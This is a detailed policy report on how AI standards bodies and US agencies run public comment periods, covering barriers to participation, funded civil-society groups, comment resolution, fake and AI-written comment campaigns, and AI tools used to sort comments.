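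If many groups ask for an extension, or download the draft and never comment, the comment period was probably too short. In a European enquiry, groups that want more time need to ask early, because only a member can request the extra four weeks, and only before the enquiry opens.

### Who may comment, and through whom

NIST and the IETF take comments directly from anyone. This is simple for the public, but the drafters have to read everything, including duplicates and comments about the wrong document. In the European system, national bodies do much of the sorting. ETUC notes that anyone in a member country can comment, even without joining the national body. According to CEN's *2025 Report to the European Commission*, 31 national bodies (91%) had online platforms for comments on national drafts.

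A national committee can still block a comment, and people outside the member countries have no committee to approach. For example, a Kenyan group that represents people who label data for European AI companies has no national body in CEN. An organiser who wants to keep the national route could also open a direct mailbox and copy everything it receives to the relevant national bodies. If the national bodies forward hardly any comments from non-profits but the mailbox receives many, the national bodies are screening comments too strictly.

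Some organisations can comment without going through the national bodies. Adam Leon Smith counts 17 with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 that could comment on EN 18286, including ETUC, ANEC and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The four Annex III organisations can also submit a formal opinion on a draft, which CEN's committees have promised to consider and give feedback on. CEN received 57 of these opinions across all subjects in 2025, and 15 were unfavourable.

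### Whether to publish comments, and what to promise

Publishing the comments lets other people check them. If a developer writes that a test would cost $5 million, a university laboratory that runs the same test for $50,000 can reply. The organiser could allow two extra weeks for such replies. Publication also helps outsiders see whether several organisations sent the same text, and whose suggestions ended up in the standard.

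Each comment should list its author's affiliation and any client or funder with an interest in the result. But some people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who knows that their company's safety tests are weak. Companies may also leave out useful facts if everything they submit is published. The organiser can accept a confidential annex from them, as long as it publishes a summary and the reason for the secrecy. If most of the important evidence ends up in annexes, the exception is too broad.

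Finally, the organiser has to say what commenters will get in return. It could promise only to read the comments, to publish a summary of the main points, or to answer each one. At ten minutes each, answering 600 comments would take 100 hours. A small team may prefer to answer by theme, which is fine if it says so at the start. A modest promise is better than one the organiser can't keep, because people who wait months for an answer and don't get one may not comment again.

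Commenters can also ask to take part in the discussion. Under the CEN and CENELEC rules, a committee that meets to resolve comments should make it as easy as possible for commenters to attend, for example online. It isn't clear whether this includes people who commented through a national body, but it is worth asking.

### Two people, 100 pages and twelve weeks

Suppose a consumer group with two staff wants to comment on a 100-page draft in a twelve-week enquiry. Each person can spare four hours a week, so they have 96 hours. The estimates below rest on these assumptions, which are guesses and not measurements:

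- **Ordinary enquiry:** Both people read the whole draft at eight pages an hour. They write 20 comments with replacement wording, which take an hour and a half each.
- **Targeted questions:** The organiser asks five questions and marks the 20 pages that matter most to consumers. Both people read these pages, and one of them skims the other 80 at 20 pages an hour. They write eight comments.
- **Early outline:** A year before the enquiry, the organiser publishes a ten-page outline and takes comments by email. The group writes five.

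| Task | Ordinary enquiry | Targeted questions | Early outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the text and learning the procedure | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Reading the text | 25 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Reading the law and related standards | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Asking members and an outside engineer | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Writing comments | 30 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Persuading the national committee | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| **Total** | **105** | **59** | **36** |

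Responding to the ordinary enquiry would take the group nine hours more than it has. A four-week extension would add 32 hours, which is more than enough. But if the national body allows only eight weeks, the group has 64 hours and would have to leave out most of its comments. With targeted questions, it could finish even in eight weeks.

On its own, opening earlier would add ten hours to the group's work, for a total of 115. The outline would take 36 hours. The ordinary enquiry would then take only 79, because the group would already know the procedure, have its members' views and have done some of the background reading. But those 79 hours would fit into the twelve weeks, and the group could object to the scope before anyone had written the clauses. If the organiser did both, the group would need 36 hours for the outline and 33 for the enquiry, or 69 in total.

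These totals depend heavily on the assumptions. If each comment took three hours, the ordinary enquiry would need 135 hours. An AI assistant could reduce these totals. If it halved the time for reading and writing, the ordinary enquiry would take about 68 hours, including the 30 the group would still need to learn the procedure, talk to people and persuade the national committee. The group should also check whether the draft's copyright terms allow it to upload the text to an assistant. NIST asks people who use AI assistants for their comments to disclose this and to make sure that the comments still reflect real-world experience.

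A real group would also have more than one draft to read. In December 2025, four consultations relevant to the AI Act were open at once: EN 18286, the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, and international drafts on logging and human oversight. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC had postponed new JTC 21 projects that the Commission hadn't requested, which reduced the load slightly. But if each of the four drafts had been 100 pages long, the group would have needed about 400 hours to comment on them all. With 96 hours, it would have had to choose one, probably before reading the others.

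## Bringing in people who would not otherwise comment

The consumer group in that example at least had two staff who knew about the drafts and could spare time for them. Most organisations that represent patients, tenants or job applicants have nobody who does this. An open comment period gives them the same formal rights as Microsoft, which pays people to use them.

### What keeps people out

Most of the evidence on AI standards comes from two small sets of interviews. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), an early account by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, draws on interviews with seven people in spring 2022, most of them JTC 21 experts. It also draws on an online workshop with 25 participants, fewer than half of whom answered its polls. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a French doctoral thesis, reports interviews with 16 JTC 21 experts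 between April and October 2024. These experts came from large technology companies, small firms, universities, public authorities and consumer groups.

These samples are too small to show how common each barrier is. Nearly all the interviewees had joined a committee, so the interviews probably understate the barriers that keep people out completely.

Time is the barrier that comes up most. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who followed JTC 21 for the trade union confederation ETUC, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that each standard took him two to ten hours a month. At that rate, following all 35 documents JTC 21 had in development in July 2026 would take 70 to 350 hours a month, or half to two and a half full-time jobs. One of Gornet's interviewees spent 300 hours a year on a single working group. Another had up to 11 hours of meetings a week and sometimes followed two meetings at once on separate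 computers. When the institute asked civil society groups outside JTC 21 whether they could find this much time, one was unsure and the rest said no.

Taking part only occasionally is also difficult. Chiara Giovannini of the consumer group ANEC said that some national consumer organisations had missed meetings and lost their good standing under their standards body's rules, and that the body then disregarded their contributions.

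Money is another barrier, because standards bodies don't pay the experts and many national bodies charge them a membership fee. Some of Gornet's interviewees struggled to get a fee waiver they were entitled to. Plenary meetings, often held in another country, last about three days at JTC 21 and five at SC 42. A company can treat the time and money as an investment, but a university has no product to sell, and work on an unsigned standard doesn't count as a publication. One academic thought taking part was putting their career at risk.

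Newcomers also have to learn the jargon. One interviewee described sitting among about thirty strangers who talked in document numbers, and another said you had to be "a bit of a masochist" to join. The committees work in English, which isn't most experts' first language. One person got hundreds of comments on grammar, typing errors and style on their first ISO draft. AI assistants can now translate a draft or explain its acronyms in seconds, so jargon and language are probably much smaller barriers than they were, at least for people who are allowed to upload the text.

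Many organisations don't know that the process exists or why it matters to them. Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, thought few trade unionists saw how standards were relevant to their work. Even groups that specialise in AI policy may not respond. Giovannini asked a coalition of fifteen such groups how to reword some vague legal requirements, and none replied.

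Some participants' behavior in meetings is another problem, and more time and money wouldn't fix it. One of Gornet's interviewees explained that someone who didn't want a standard could spend three hours on one paragraph until the other experts got fed up and left. Industry's technical knowledge, which company experts pointed to, doesn't justify wearing people down. A convenor could reduce the damage by setting a time limit for each clause and settling what remains in writing.

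*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic paper, also concludes that experts from non-profits, small firms and universities struggle to keep up with large multinationals, but it relies on a 2019 study for this.

### Four groups that the EU pays to take part

The EU's main remedy is to fund the four Annex III organisations and give them a right to join the committees. The table shows the average EU support they received per year for all standards work, as the European Commission reported it to the European Ombudsman.

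| Organisation | Speaks for | EU support per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work, apparently without joining the technical discussions |
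| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness and is active in several working groups |

This adds up to about €4.2 million a year, but it has to cover everything from toys to lifts. If ETUC spent a tenth of its grant on AI, it would have €36,600, which probably wouldn't pay for one full-time expert. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of the groups' costs of taking part. That may be true of the work they do now, but it doesn't mean they can afford to do more. Saint-Aubin said even the funded groups didn't have enough people to join every working group of a committee.

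ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report written with the other three groups and with CEN, CENELEC and others, sets out what the four groups can do although they cannot vote. They can join any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group without applying. In committees they are observers, but in the working groups, which write the text, their experts have the same rights as everyone else. They can also submit formal opinions on drafts and appeal against decisions. Giovannini said appeals took too much work for ANEC to use them as often as it wanted.

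The results reported to the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2022 were modest. ETUC commented on a 60-page standard and found its suggestions in one footnote. ANEC contributed to another standard for six years and changed one line. But David Filip, who worked for Huawei's research centre in Ireland and led an ISO working group, said that even industry experts were lucky to get one to three of their lines into a final text.

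Counting lines also misses what people change before there is a text. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with shaping his group's agenda, which had mostly focused on industry and innovation, by pointing out where standards could support decent work. In a group on algorithmic bias at the engineering association IEEE, people without a computer science background suggested annexes on cultural differences and on the law in different countries. The group's chair said nobody else would have included them. These examples suggest that funding should start when a committee is planning its work, well before the public enquiry.

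The four groups also leave out many of the people affected by AI. One funded group represents the environment but none represents students, although the AI Act covers AI in education. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed new funded categories for areas such as privacy, education and elections. This would require changing the EU's 2012 regulation on standards. The Commission has now proposed to replace that regulation, so supporters have a good opportunity to raise the idea.

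Without a new category, most organisations can't qualify. A funded group needs mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of EU countries, and no organisation at the institute's workshop had them. An organisation can instead apply to be an unfunded liaison of CEN and CENELEC, but it needs representatives in at least four member countries. Fewer than a quarter of the organisations polled met that condition, which means no more than two, since at most 12 people answered the polls. The study's lead author applied for liaison status for a student-led non-profit in 2021 and was turned down.

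Some groups take part without Annex III status. The European Commission names the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit as active in JTC 21. It has also funded projects to help civil society and small firms participate.

National bodies can reserve seats too. A review of European national bodies, cited by ECOS, found that 57% had permanent places for small firms and societal groups in their governing or advisory bodies, while 27% had no such measures. People in these seats have some influence over a body's policy, but they don't write standards.

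### JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness

JTC 21 created its task group on inclusiveness in January 2023 at the initiative of SBS and ETUC. ETUC has chaired it from the start, and ANEC later provided a co-chair. SBS, other civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and Commission officials also attend its monthly meetings.

The task group's main publication is a free newsletter on AI standards, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. It covers drafts open for comment, the activities of each working group and upcoming EU consultations. This is very useful for people who already follow the subject, but newcomers may find it much harder to use, since the November 2025 issue from ETUC lists more than 30 international documents by number, most with only a title. The committees' confidentiality rules also limit what the newsletter can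 include about unfinished drafts, and it refers readers to their national standards body for details.

After surveying JTC 21's members, the task group proposed several measures to make the work more inclusive. The proposals and the survey results are on the committee's internal platform, so the people the measures are meant to bring in can't read them. Outsiders also can't check whether JTC 21 adopted any of the measures. The task group should ask for permission to publish the list, which presumably contains no text from a draft standard.

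### Grants, training and credit for individual experts

The Commission also supports individuals through StandICT, a programme that pays European experts for travel or for time spent on standards. One of Gornet's interviewees said the money wasn't much but supported their work. Others complained that only a few dozen people received grants for all digital standards, that they had to apply again each time, and that well-established experts were often turned down. The programme may also have missed eligible people. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, its website suggested in 2023 that grants were only for international work, although they could also cover work in CEN and CENELEC.

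A better grant would last as long as the work on one standard. Saint-Aubin said experts need to contribute early to have any influence during comment resolution, and one of Gornet's interviewees described a commitment of at least three years. An academic whose grant ends after one year may have to leave just before the drafters start deciding which comments to accept. A better grant would also depend on contributions instead of registration, because some registered experts advertise their role in standards without taking an active part.

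Training is cheaper than paying experts. Newcomers at large companies often have colleagues who can explain the procedure, and interviewees wanted national bodies to offer courses and mentors to everyone else. After Towers organised a training session with ETUC, several of her colleagues became interested enough to attend a workshop on a British centre for AI standards, which is a small sign that training works. Another interviewee suggested that CEN and CENELEC employ staff to organise meetings, take minutes and help editors, which would give volunteers more time to work on the text.

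Academics might also take part more often if they got credit for it. One academic proposed printing contributors' names on a standard, as on a journal article. A small-firm expert objected that a standard should represent a whole sector, not personal opinions. Experts can already get a certificate of their contribution, so universities could count it in promotion decisions.

Bringing in more people has drawbacks. One interviewee said that civil society representatives with less technical knowledge slowed the work and made it harder to reach consensus. Filip agreed that a broader group takes longer but thought the benefits were worth it. He is probably right for a safety standard, especially if newcomers get some training and join before the group settles its definitions.

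### Outreach, plain-language summaries and hearings

The Ada Lovelace Institute's workshop was also a small test of outreach. The organisers invited at least one civil society organisation from every country in CEN and CENELEC, including groups that work on poverty and other subjects outside technology. Most of those who accepted already specialised in technology policy. Groups without that background tended not to reply or said they felt uncomfortable discussing a subject outside their expertise. Some people agreed to come only if they could just listen.

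Asking such organisations about the subjects they know would probably work better. Adam Leon Smith, who represented Britain's standards body in JTC 21, said he would welcome an expert on homelessness when drafting a standard related to banking. That expert may have no opinion on a statistical test for bias, but could point out that a system that requires a fixed address will reject many homeless people.

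A plain-language summary of the draft can make this kind of question easier to answer, especially if it includes an example of someone harmed by an AI system. An outside group should write or at least check the summary, since the drafters may not notice their own omissions. ANEC tried something similar in October 2025 with a public webinar and a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect consumers and fundamental rights. ETUC's account covers the materials but not how many people attended or whether anyone used the checklist to comment on a draft.

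Hearings suit people who would rather talk than write. Ten people could each speak for fifteen minutes in a single evening, and the organiser could turn their statements into written comments for them to approve. The organiser would need to pay for interpreters and childcare, and make sure some of the drafters attend. Otherwise a hearing could easily become a public relations event. AI standards bodies have little experience with hearings, so it would be best to try one on a single draft and see whether it produces comments that the written round missed.

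### Citizens' panels

All these methods still attract people who have a reason to come. A citizens' panel avoids this by using a lottery to choose members of the public, usually with quotas for characteristics such as age and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject and write recommendations. During its presidency of the EU Council in 2024, Belgium held such a panel on AI, in which 60 people met over three weekends. They addressed their recommendations to politicians, not to a standards committee.

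AI developers have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI assistant should follow. The participants voted on each other's statements online, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. This shows that public views can influence technical work, but Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. A standards body that wants people to trust its panel should let someone else run it, and should promise to reply in writing to each recommendation.

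Panels are much better suited to questions of values than to checking a 100-page draft. JTC 21's experts told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they tried to avoid such questions. James Davenport, a computer scientist on the committee, gave the example of software that makes a shortlist for a job. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply and there are ten places on the shortlist. Should it contain five men and five women, eight men and two women, or something else? Davenport thought that lawmakers should answer this and that it was unreasonable to expect a standards committee to do it for them.

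A panel of 60 people has no mandate to make law either, but it could tell lawmakers and drafters which answers people find acceptable after hearing the arguments. Paying each member €150 a day for six days would cost €54,000, before travel, rooms and staff. That is too much to spend on each of JTC 21's 35 documents, but it could be reasonable for one question that affects many of them. The panel would need to meet before the committee settles its definitions.

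### Weaker rights in ISO and IEC

The four funded groups' gains in Europe are worth less when the work moves to ISO and IEC. ECOS explains that they have to apply separately for liaison status in each international committee. The committee's national members vote on the application with no deadline, so a group can miss an important comment stage while it waits. Some committees have rejected ECOS, ETUC and SBS. ETUC has liaison status with SC 42, but a liaison can't vote or submit the formal opinion that it could in Europe. ECOS has an obvious interest in this complaint, but CEN and CENELEC also supported the report.

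This affects European law because 34.4% of CEN's standards and 74.4% of CENELEC's came from ISO or IEC as of June 2023. When the European and international procedures run in parallel, the funded groups can comment during the enquiry, but they have no right to attend the ISO or IEC meetings where the comments are resolved. By then the international experts have usually reached a consensus. In an internal assessment from 2024, ISO found that consumer interests made up less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded in its technical bodies.

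National bodies could fix part of this without changing any rules. The report recommends that they vote for the groups' liaison applications instead of abstaining, and that CEN and CENELEC tell the groups early when they plan to hand work to an international committee.

Poorer countries have a different problem. Gornet notes that each voting country has one vote in ISO, whereas CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight. A small African country that joined SC 42 as a voting member would therefore have as much formal power as Germany. But at most 45 of ISO's more than 170 national members vote in SC 42, and a country needs experts to use its vote well. Even Europeans find SC 42 hard to follow, because some of its online meetings are late at night for them.

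StandICT doesn't solve this, because it funds European experts. SC 42 could rotate its meeting times, and richer national bodies or development agencies could pay one expert to work for several countries in a region. Those countries would have to agree on what the expert should say, which may be difficult if one makes AI systems and the others only buy them.

### Whom the funded groups speak for

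Critics can fairly object that a few specialists in Brussels aren't the public. Saint-Aubin and Giovannini both told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they struggled to interest their own national members in standards. A comment from ANEC may therefore reflect the views of a few well-informed staff more than those of Europe's consumers. The largest grant in the table also goes to SBS, which represents businesses. Small firms sometimes want clearer rules than large ones do, but they may also want rules that cost less to follow, so drafters shouldn't count SBS as speaking for the people AI systems affect.

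But a comment can be right even if its author represents hardly anyone. When a committee was setting maximum surface temperatures for household appliances, ANEC collected evidence from specialists at burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe. Industry representatives preferred to keep those limits, according to Giovannini. The evidence would have been just as good if ANEC had had no members. A committee should judge such a comment on its evidence, but it should not claim to have consulted consumers just because ANEC took part.

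The groups' dependence on the Commission is harder to dismiss. The Commission funds the groups, requests the standards, decides whether to cite them, and wants the late AI standards finished. A funded group might hesitate to call for a delay or criticise the Commission's request. Giovannini did say that policymakers should either greatly increase funding for civil society or stop using standards to carry out public policy. This shows some independence, although it is also a request for more money.

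Other funders can reduce the dependence but have their own aims. The European AI & Society Fund, for example, supported ANEC's webinar. The Ada Lovelace Institute's study received money from the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab while IBM had employees in JTC 21, but it still criticised industry's dominance. Long grants from several sources are probably the best protection, ideally with someone outside the Commission's AI department choosing who gets them. Each group could also state in its comments whom it consulted, so that drafters can tell a survey of 2,000 members from the opinion of two staff and an engineer.

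## Sorting and answering the comments

When a comment period closes at ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC, the drafters decide what to change in response to each comment, using a table with one row per comment. A commenter who objects to five clauses should fill in five rows, because the drafters go through the text clause by clause and could easily miss a point in a long letter.

### One row in the table

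Each row shows who sent the comment, which clause it concerns, and whether the point is general, technical or editorial. It then gives the comment, the change the commenter wants, and the drafters' decision. This is a row for an invented comment on an invented AI risk standard:

| Sent by | Clause | Type | Comment | Proposed change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National body, for a tenants' association | 6.2 | Technical | Providers must assess risks to "users". The user of tenant-screening software is the landlord, so a provider can ignore the tenants it wrongly rejects. | Replace "users" with "users and people affected by the system's output". | Accepted in part. New text: "users and people directly affected by the system's output". Providers can't identify everyone who feels an indirect effect. |

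The association did well here, partly because it gave an example and supplied wording that the editor could paste in. The drafters also gave a reason that the association can dispute at the next revision, for instance by pointing out that "directly" may leave out the tenant's children. If they had only written "Noted", the association wouldn't know whether they disagreed or hadn't understood.

The working group's experts make these decisions in meetings. The editor often fills in a proposed decision for every row beforehand, so that the group can accept the spelling corrections all at once and discuss only the rows somebody contests. This saves days, but if the editor proposes rejecting a comment from someone who isn't at the meeting, there may be nobody to contest it. Commenters who are allowed to attend should ask for the proposed decisions in advance.

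Working groups normally decide by consensus rather than by vote. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so the convenor has to judge whether an objection is serious enough to count. If the experts split evenly over a change, the old wording will usually stay, which favours the people who wrote it. If consensus on a whole committee draft is in doubt, a two-thirds majority of the countries voting can send it to the enquiry. US bodies that follow ANSI's rules have a stricter duty to objectors. If they can't satisfy an objector, they must show the objection and their reply to the voting members, who can then change their votes.

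JTC 21 also has little time to resolve comments. In November 2025, it presented a calendar with strict time limits for doing so. At the time, its risk management group was finishing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests", according to ETUC. If the group spent 40 hours in meetings on 400 requests, each would get an average of six minutes.

The completed table usually stays inside the standards system. CEN reports that it replied to all the comments it received from national bodies, the other European standards organisations and the European Commission. A charity or researcher who wrote a comment isn't on that list and has to ask the national body what happened to the comment. An organiser not bound by these rules could publish the whole table with the final text.

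### Who owes an answer

US agencies writing binding rules have a different duty. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, they must respond to significant comments when they issue the final rule. A comment is significant, roughly, if it gives a reason that could change the rule or undermine the agency's case for it. An agency can answer an objection raised by 10,000 people in a single paragraph, but a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignores a serious objection, even if only one person raised it.

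Agencies don't have to answer responses to a request for information, because there is no proposed rule yet. NIST published a summary of the responses on AI agent security, but nobody could have sued it for leaving out an argument. Agencies don't have to answer comments on voluntary guidance either. Much of what the US government asks the public about AI falls into these two groups.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) measured how often US agencies respond to public comments. They collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to match them with the agencies' responses. They could link only about 18% of the comments to a response. When they grouped near-identical comments, 27% to 87% of the groups had a response, depending on the agency. The agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11%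 and disagreed with 35%. For the remaining 29%, the response only acknowledged the comment, was unclear or wasn't relevant.

The matching behind these figures is imperfect. In a test on a proceeding where the agency had cited individual comments, it found 88% of the known matches. But the gap between 18% of comments and at least 27% of groups is what one would expect if agencies mostly answer arguments rather than people.

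The duty to answer comments matters more than the number of comments. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, an essay on AI and US rule-making, compares answering to teaching, in which people often discover a gap in their own understanding while they explain something. An official who has to write down why an objection is wrong may find that it isn't. A committee that only has to report "we received 600 comments and considered them all" doesn't have to explain why it rejected any of them. The duty is weaker if nobody outside can read the answers, because the drafters can then get away with bad ones.

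### Form letters and stolen names

In a form-letter campaign, an organisation writes a letter and asks its supporters to send it. If 5,000 nurses send the same letter about an AI standard for hospitals, the drafters have one argument to answer and some evidence that nurses care about it. This is a legitimate way to take part, unlike submitting a false comment, whose supposed author doesn't exist or never agreed to it.

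In the best-known case, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed in 2017 to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and an investigation by the New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for the repeal. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for the campaign, or about 49 cents per fake comment. It hired six companies to recruit real supporters by offering prizes such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Three of the companies, named by Insurance Journal (2023) as LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, later paid $615,000 in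 penalties and repaid profits for using millions of people's identities without their consent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reported that the Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud.

Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* reports that another 7.7 million fake comments apparently came from one 19-year-old college student. The student wanted to keep the net neutrality rules, so the totals for both sides were unreliable.

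*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, argues that the outrage over this case rests on a misunderstanding, although agencies should still try to filter out fake comments. Rule-making isn't a vote, so a million fake comments with no new argument shouldn't change anything. This is right about the law, though the people whose names the companies used still had good reason to be angry. But officials may care about numbers even when they legally shouldn't, and the National Academy of Public Administration warns that the process loses credibility if people believe fake comments could sway it.

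### Comments written with AI

In 2017, a campaign that wanted its comments to look different from one another had to mix and match prepared sentences, but AI can now write each comment separately. In the most important recent case, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have put a fee on gas heaters. Most of the district's agenda items get fewer than six comments, but it had received more than 20,000 opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that sells "AI-powered" advocacy.

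Planning Magazine reports that the district contacted about 175 of the senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they hadn't sent anything. Even if those five were a random sample, the overall share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The district drew no firm conclusion.

A Los Angeles Times report, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, does not fully support that headline. It is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people, so many of the senders may have been real. The board also had other reasons to vote no, including opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat of legal action. Still, insiders at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. California lawmakers asked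 for an investigation in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

Similar campaigns have targeted other energy projects, and some agencies are considering ways to screen out AI-written comments, according to a Bloomberg report that Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes. But AI comments aren't everywhere. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a check of 144 comments from two FCC proceedings. A detection program classed 91% as fully human and only two comments as fully AI-written. The sample is small and the detector makes mistakes. Both proceedings mainly attracted companies and advocacy groups, which have less use for a flood of emails. (An AI wrote the post, as it cheerfully admits.)

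A ban on AI-written comments would also hurt people who need help writing. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, asked people to draft comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education, and reviewers rated the comments written with it more highly. The Social Science Research Council, which summarises the study, suggests this may matter most for less-educated people, whose comments might otherwise not be taken seriously. But using the model didn't improve participants' understanding of the policy, so a polished comment is now weaker evidence that its author knows the subject.

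AI-written comments may also be less varied than they look. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human and AI essays on 195 debates from The New York Times. Within a debate, 65.3% of the humans' main arguments were unique, against 3.4% of the AI models'. Software that searches for identical wording could therefore count 10,000 AI-written comments as 10,000 separate opinions, even if they made only a handful of different arguments.

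The models also have their own slant. Spangher and colleagues asked them to comment on proposed US rules and found that most models overlapped most with government commenters (up to 68% of claims) and least with labour unions (as little as 26%). A union member who asks an AI assistant for "a comment on this draft" may get one the union would disagree with. It is better to tell the assistant what happened at work and ask for help with the wording.

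### AI tools that sort comments

At least seven US federal agencies also report using AI to analyse the comments they receive, according to Spangher and colleagues. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool that judges whether a commenter supports a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and sentiment (Lee, 2026, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*). The Environmental Protection Agency has announced that it may use AI to help it read and respond to comments (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*).

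The British government has built its own tool, Consult. It makes a list of themes from all the responses, lets officials edit the list, and then assigns each response to one or more themes. These are the main measured results for such tools:

| Test | AI result | Two human teams or reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Four models on a US food-aid rule: support or oppose | 91–96% correct | Not measured |
| The same models: main theme, from a fixed list | 41–70% correct | Not measured |
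| Consult on Scottish rules for cosmetic procedures | Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses | Exact agreement on 62% of responses, in an earlier test |
| Consult on a review of the water industry | Agreed with one or both human teams 83% of the time | Agreed with each other 55% of the time |

The first two rows come from *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which tested the models on 1,260 comments and checked their accuracy on 150. The models were good at telling supporters from opponents, but that is the least useful part of the job. A drafter who learns that 58% of people dislike clause 6.2 still needs to know what is wrong with it.

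The models were much worse at identifying themes, partly because one comment can fit several. A convenience store worker wrote that a fixed minimum display of each food would make perishable items spoil. One model labelled this a burden on small stores, another labelled it inventory waste, and the other two labelled it small business impact. All three labels are plausible, but an official who reads only "small business impact" won't learn about the spoilage. When the models could choose their own themes, all four agreed on 1.4% of the comments. Newer models may do better, but some comments will still fit more than one theme.

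Consult did roughly as well as a second human reviewer. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 0.76 out of 1 on the Scottish consultation, using an F1 score, which penalizes both missing and wrong themes. In the earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other. But the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's answer before they gave their own, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

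The 83% for the water review also needs care. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* explains that Consult only had to match one of two teams. If agreement means identical themes, the figures imply that Consult matched each team about 60% to 69% of the time on average, which is still more often than the teams matched each other.

A more serious weakness is that Consult rarely flagged responses that didn't fit its list of themes. In the Scottish test, it applied the label "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times by the reviewers. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes, and the officials later thought that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult had generated and then condensed. But a point that fits no existing theme may be the one the drafters hadn't thought of. Consult ranked the common themes nearly correctly, which is good enough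 for summarizing public opinion but far from enough for finding a missing safety test.

Consult saves a lot of time and money. It sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). In the Scottish test, reviewers typically took 23 seconds per response. At that speed, checking all 50,000 would take about 320 hours, so the experts could have checked only a small share individually. The UK Government has said it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response.

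This would be risky for a US agency that has to answer every significant comment. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) points out that an agency may be unable to verify an AI summary without reading all the comments. He suggests testing the tool on past rules, or checking whether its summary includes a sample of comments that staff already consider significant. Aida worries more about agencies using AI to write their answers. An agency could tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments", and a junior official given the same instruction would be more likely to develop doubts halfway through. She proposes that agencies disclose when they use AI for this work, and perhaps which models and prompts they use.

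Most organisers of AI standards don't yet get more comments than they can read. NIST's consultation on agent identity drew about 600 responses, and at three minutes each, one person could read them all in 30 hours. At that scale, people should read everything and use AI to look for points they missed. Organisers who receive 50,000 comments will need AI to sort them, but people should still read everything labelled "Other" and a random sample of the rest.

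### Whom each choice favours

| Choice | Who gains |
|---|---|
| Count comments | Groups with long mailing lists, and anyone who can pay for a campaign |
| Weigh reasons | Organisations with engineers and lawyers |
| Verify identity | Established organisations, and people who don't mind giving their names |
| Allow anonymity | Employees who know of a problem, but also people who invent commenters |
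| Group duplicates | Drafters with little time, and anyone with an unusual point |
| Keep each comment separate | Campaigns, and supporters who added something of their own |

A standards committee should weigh reasons, but it has to define "reason" broadly, because a filter for substance can easily go wrong. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation (2026)*, a study of comments on US AI policy, dropped every comment under two pages to find those with substance. This removed 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. That may be reasonable for a study of how commenters cite evidence, but the same filter would have removed the invented tenants' comment, which is about thirty words long.

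The number of comments is still useful for some questions. If 40 hospitals write that they can't run a test, that is better evidence about its cost than a letter from one hospital. In such cases the committee should count hospitals rather than emails, and ask a few of the hospitals for details.

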